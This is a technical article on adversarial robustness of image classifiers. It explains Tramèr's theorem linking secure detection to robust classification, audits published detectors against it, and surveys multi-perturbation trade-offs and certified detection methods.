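Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work in much the same way. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A receiver who gets 011 knows something went wrong, whether noise flipped one bit or two. The code therefore detects up to two errors. Correcting 011 to the nearest valid codeword gives 111, which is right if noise flipped one bit but wrong if it flipped two. In general, a code that detects n errors can correct about half as many. Unlike an engineer, who can choose codewords that are far apart, a defender has to work with whatever images people send.

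Tramèr's construction defines a classifier explicitly, but nobody could run it because the search is too large. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can move by up to four brightness levels either way, which gives up to 9³⁰⁷² images to check, or about 10²⁹³¹. Gradient descent would be faster but could miss the accepted images.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

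Tramèr also proved the converse, by building a detector from a robust classifier. To test an image x̂, the detector searches within ε/2 of it for any point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects x̂ if there is one. This detector is secure at distance ε for every image on which the classifier is robust at ε/2.

The proof shows that if the classifier handles a clean image x robustly, any altered image that the detector accepts with a wrong label must be more than ε from x. The classifier gives the right label to every point within ε/2 of x and the same wrong label to every point within ε/2 of the altered image. If the two images were within ε of each other, the point halfway between them would have both labels, which is impossible.

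This detector handles both kinds of perturbation. A near-optimal one stops just past the decision boundary, where a point with another label is close by, so the detector rejects the image. A noisy one can go far enough past the boundary to be accepted, but only by moving at least ε/2 to leave the region around the clean image and at least another ε/2 beyond the boundary, which exceeds the allowed perturbation size.

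The detector also rejects clean images that lie within ε/2 of a boundary, so its accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the best result at that budget. Tramèr's construction would turn it into a detector for 16/255 with 75% robust accuracy. But the detector would reject at least 18% of all clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly, compared with the 5% that most detector papers allow.

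Tramèr states the converse for any metric, which is too broad because under some metrics two points may have no midpoint. With L2 or L∞, the average of two images is always halfway between them. The converse can fail when distance is the number of changed positions. In the three-bit code, choosing the nearest valid word corrects any single error, and therefore every error within a distance of 1.5, because distances are whole numbers. The converse would then give a detector for three errors, but three errors turn 000 into 111, a valid word that any working detector has to accept. The original theorem still holds for any metric because its proof uses only the triangle inequality.

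### Checking published detectors

The theorem translates a result for a detector into one for a classifier. Ignoring computing time, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 is equivalent to a classifier with 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data managed about 79% at 4/255. Detector papers routinely reported results equivalent to such a large improvement without comment, although a researcher who announced a classifier at 90% would have faced many questions.

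Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave no robust accuracy with detection, Tramèr estimated it from other figures:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images)

For one detector, published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021, the three terms on CIFAR-10 were at most 20%, 19% and 5% at an L2 budget of 4. They sum to at most 44%, so the theorem implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. The same paper's MNIST test used an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often submit a genuine image of another digit.

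The formula may understate the true figure, because it counts a clean image twice if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector also rejects it. But it favors the detectors in another way, because Tramèr treated their miss rates as worst cases, though many of the papers had tested only a few fixed attacks. Some of the researchers may never have meant their miss rates to be read that way, so the survey doesn't show that each group made a false claim.

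For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best known classifier. For example, the results Miller and colleagues reported for their 2019 detector amount to a robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

Tramèr describes the 12 as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for all but three. Yu's two-test detector on ImageNet, Grosse's on MNIST and Feinman's on CIFAR-10 were ahead by only two to seven percentage points, and gaps that small could come from error in the estimate.

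Only the robustness claims for Roth's and Jha's detectors implied nothing surprising. Roth's had an estimated robust accuracy of 66% at 8/255, below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. Yet logit mimicry later evaded Roth's detector almost every time. The test can therefore give reason to doubt a detector, but passing it doesn't show that the detector is robust.

### Whether the gap has closed

Classifiers have improved since then. Tramèr's CIFAR-10 comparisons come from a 2021 classifier. A version of it trained on extra data ranks 11th on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 66.56% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The best classifier in Bunzel's list now scores almost nine points higher. Bunzel also reports records of 87.28% for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 62.12% for ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

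These budgets rarely match the ones in Tramèr's survey. But robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the record at a small budget is an upper bound on the record at any larger one. The table compares some of the implied classifiers with these bounds.

| Detector | Implied classifier accuracy | Best classifier in the survey | Ceiling from current records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin (2020), CIFAR-10 | 90% at L2 0.85 | 66% | 87% |
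| Lee (2018), CIFAR-10 | 81% at L∞ 10/255 | 59% | 75% |
| Li (2019), CIFAR-10 | 80% at L∞ 13/255 | 44% | 75% |
| Ma and Liu (2019), CIFAR-10 | 96% at L∞ 2/255 | 85% | 95% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), ImageNet | 76% at L∞ 5/255 | 30% | 62% |

All five would still be records. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in Bunzel's L∞ list gets more than about 95% of clean images right, so none can reach the 96% under attack that Ma and Liu's result implied. Their ImageNet result, however, is probably no longer surprising. It implied 68% accuracy at 1/255, and a classifier that keeps 62% at 4/255 may well reach that.

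The ceilings can't settle Miller's case, because a record of 87% at a distance of 0.5 is compatible with 75% at 1.45. Classifiers would have had to gain 45 points at the larger distance to close that gap. Such a gain is unlikely given that they gained nine points at the usual L∞ budget, though the two budgets measure different things.

The same arithmetic applies to newer detectors. If RADAR's CIFAR-10 results (1% of attacks successful, 5% false positives and up to 8% error on clean images) were worst-case figures, its robust accuracy would be at least 86% at 16/255. That would imply a classifier with 86% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 11 points above the record. It is more likely that the attacks on RADAR were weak.

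### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr's theorem shows that secure detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, not that it is impossible. Robust classification is probably possible, because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures.

The check on published detectors also depends on the unproved assumption that slow classifiers can't easily be much more robust than fast ones. This matters because the classifier that a detector implies is impossibly slow. If the assumption is false, a detector that implies a slow classifier with record robustness would be unremarkable.

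Tramèr offers some evidence that computing power is not what limits classifiers' robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that on one artificial problem, learning a robust classifier takes more training data than learning an ordinary one, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the failures are on new images. The theorem's construction adds only a long search for each input image, not more training data, and nobody knows how to get much robustness that way.

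There is also evidence against the assumption. Researchers have constructed artificial problems in which a robust classifier exists, but any such classifier needs an impractical amount of computation. And several high-ranking classifiers on RobustBench were trained on synthetic images, 20 million in one case and 100 million in another. Generating these images takes computing time rather than new photographs, so computation can partly replace data. But that computation goes into training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation afterwards. On balance the assumption looks reasonable, but relying on it makes the check a plausibility argument rather than a proof.

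The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, which adversarial patches don't have. These attacks replace one small region of an image with anything the attacker likes. Suppose an attacker changes a 5 × 5 square in the top left corner and then another in the bottom right. Each change is a small patch, but the smallest square that covers both is the whole image. This violates the triangle inequality, so the proof fails for patches.

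The proof assumes the detector judges each image on its own by a fixed rule, so it doesn't cover tests on batches of images. It covers stateful detectors only when the attacker prepares the image offline.

### Accuracy and robustness

The theorem lets researchers transfer some known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain problems, any classifier with high accuracy on clean inputs must have a high error rate under L∞ attacks of size ε. If a detector avoided that error rate at 2ε, the theorem would turn it into a classifier that avoided it at ε, which is impossible. So the limit applies to detectors at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget as ε/2, which does not follow from the theorem.)

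In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) reached a similar result directly for a two-class problem in which the system may decline to answer. No matter which inputs it declines, the system can become more robust only by performing worse on unaltered inputs.

### Several kinds of perturbation at once

A universal threat within one L∞ budget is already hard to defend against, and a real attacker might also change a few pixels by a lot or rotate the picture slightly. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that for some problems a classifier can't be robust to two kinds of perturbation at once.

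Their example is an artificial problem with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which usually equals the label, and many weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is slightly positive for +1 and slightly negative for −1. Suppose x₀ equals the label 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features with means of ±0.02. For the label +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. A classifier could therefore use either x₀ or the sum.

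An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can't change the sign of x₀, but can shift every weak feature by 0.04 and their sum by 400, which makes the sum useless as a signal. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2, which caps the total change, can turn x₀ from +1 into −1, but can shift the sum by at most 2, which hardly affects it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across these two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1.

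Tramèr's claim that this trade-off also applies to detectors is true only with a qualification. If an attacker may use either an L∞ or an L1 perturbation, the allowed perturbations form a union of two balls, which is not a ball in any one metric. In the proof, the attacker's half-step could then be of one kind and the search's half-step of the other. The two steps combined are a mixed perturbation, which the detector was not required to withstand.

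A simple detector for the same problem shows that this matters. It accepts an input only if x₀ and the sum have the same sign. With both budgets doubled to 0.08 and 4, the L∞ attacker can flip the sum but not x₀, and the L1 attacker can flip x₀ but almost never the sum. Either flip makes the signs disagree, so the detector rejects the input. Its robust accuracy with detection is about 93%, practically the same as its accuracy on clean inputs. No classifier can beat 50% even at half those budgets, so detection is much easier than classification here.

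An attacker can also mix the two kinds of perturbation, using half of each budget. A shift of 0.04 in every weak feature flips the sign of the sum, and a change of 2 flips the sign of x₀. The signs then agree on the wrong label, so the detector accepts the input and robust accuracy falls to about 2%.

No other detector could do much better against mixtures. All the mixtures of an L∞ and an L1 perturbation form a ball under a single norm, so Tramèr's theorem applies to them. A detector with a robust accuracy above 50% against mixtures at the doubled budgets would give a classifier with a robust accuracy above 50% at the original budgets, which Tramèr and Boneh ruled out. For this problem, then, a detector can withstand either kind of attack on its own but not a combination of the two, which an attacker free to use any method can choose.

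Tramèr and Boneh also studied mixed attacks on plain classifiers. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, because if one full budget moves the score by a and the other by b, a mixture moves it by a weighted average of the two, which is never more than the larger. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way. Mixing L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts was stronger than either attack alone, even against linear classifiers. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in another simple setting, no linear classifier does better than trivial accuracy against such combinations.

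The trade-off also occurs with real images, although it is milder than in the artificial problem. Training against several kinds of perturbation usually lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's networks by 5 to 10 points, compared with training against each kind separately. An MNIST network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks did much worse. It seemed to resist gradient attacks of all three types, but its accuracy was only 52% when the test included attacks that don't use gradients.

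More recent classifiers are also more robust under some norms than others. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks under several norms. The table shows the robust accuracy of four of these networks, none of which has a detector.

| Trained against | L1 budget of 12 | L2 budget of 0.5 | L∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (Gowal) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
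| L2 (Rade) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 (Jiang) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ (Maini) | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The network trained against L∞ attacks has almost no protection against L1 attacks. The network trained only against L2 attacks does better against all three types of attack than the network trained on all three. The networks differ in size and training data, so the kind of training explains only part of these differences.

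The ranking of defences also depends on the size of the perturbation. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. A defence that does well against small perturbations can therefore be a poor choice against larger ones, even under the same norm.

### Certified detectors

All of those accuracies were measured by running attacks, so better attacks could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof for each image that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. Only such proofs directly establish security against the universal threat. Sheikholeslami and colleagues argue that detectors need them because adaptive attacks have broken most detectors that lack them.

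Interval bound propagation is one way to get a proof. It tracks the range of values each unit in a network could take. For example, the two-pixel classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 gives −1 for the image (0.2, 0.1). If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1, f can change by at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. It stays between −1.7 and −0.3, so its sign, and therefore the label, cannot change.

The interval method's ranges become too wide in a deep network. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the method treats them separately and gives a range from −1 to 1. The error grows with each layer. An image that fails certification may therefore still be safe, and the certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true accuracy.

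Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, applied this method to a network with an extra "abstain" class, a. For an image with true label y, they require for every wrong class k that

min over x̂ within ε of max( Z(x̂)ᵧ − Z(x̂)ₖ , Z(x̂)ₐ − Z(x̂)ₖ ) ≥ 0

At every point in the ball, either the true class or the abstain class must score at least as high as the wrong class k, so k never has the highest score alone. Grosse trained the extra class on examples of particular attacks, but Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained their network on the bounds.

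Their certified robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was about 37% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr compared these results with those of a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues, which had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector thus achieved nearly the same accuracy at twice the classifier's distance, as the theorem would suggest. Two pairs of numbers are weak evidence, and Tramèr notes that the comparison means less for certified defences, because any classifier that really is robust could be certified given enough computing time.

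Getting these proofs requires giving up a lot of accuracy. The detector for 8/255 was right on only 44% of clean images, and the one for 16/255 on 34%, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Nearly all the images that the 16/255 system handled correctly were also provably safe. By comparison, the best uncertified classifier gets 75% right under attack at 8/255 without a detector.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single abstain class with several, because one class may not be able to cover all the ways altered images look wrong. In principle, an extra layer could merge several abstain classes into one, but it also widens the intervals. In a small test with 400 points, the method failed to certify 13 with two abstain classes and 21 with the equivalent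 deeper network.

Adding abstain classes to a shallow network improved its performance on CIFAR-10 only up to four classes. Performance then declined, and with ten classes it was worse than with one. Several of the classes had learned to detect the same altered images. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this by penalizing underused abstain classes, and report gains of more than five points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

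The gain for their larger network is less clear. They list an error of 60.29% at 8/255, against 63.63% for the earlier detector, and label both as PGD success rates. But 63.63% is the provable error that Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported. If both numbers are provable errors, certified accuracy rose from about 36% to 40%. If 60.29% is PGD's success rate, certified accuracy could be below 40%.

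Randomised smoothing offers another route, for L2 budgets. The defender adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes the most common label. *Cohen and colleagues* proved in 2019 that if this label comes up with probability p, above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Tramèr's converse turns this into a detector that someone could actually run. It accepts an image only if R is at least ε/2, and it is then secure at distance ε for every clean image that it accepts with the right label. Huang's noise test has no such guarantee.

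The drawback is that certification is slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, and certifying 50,000 images with that many copies takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. A detector would have to repeat this for every image it receives. *RRISE* describes a faster method, in which a second network predicts the outcome of the noise test and a one-time calibration provides a guarantee that holds with high probability. Such calibration normally assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A detector can't rely on that assumption, because an attacker could choose images for which the prediction is wrong.
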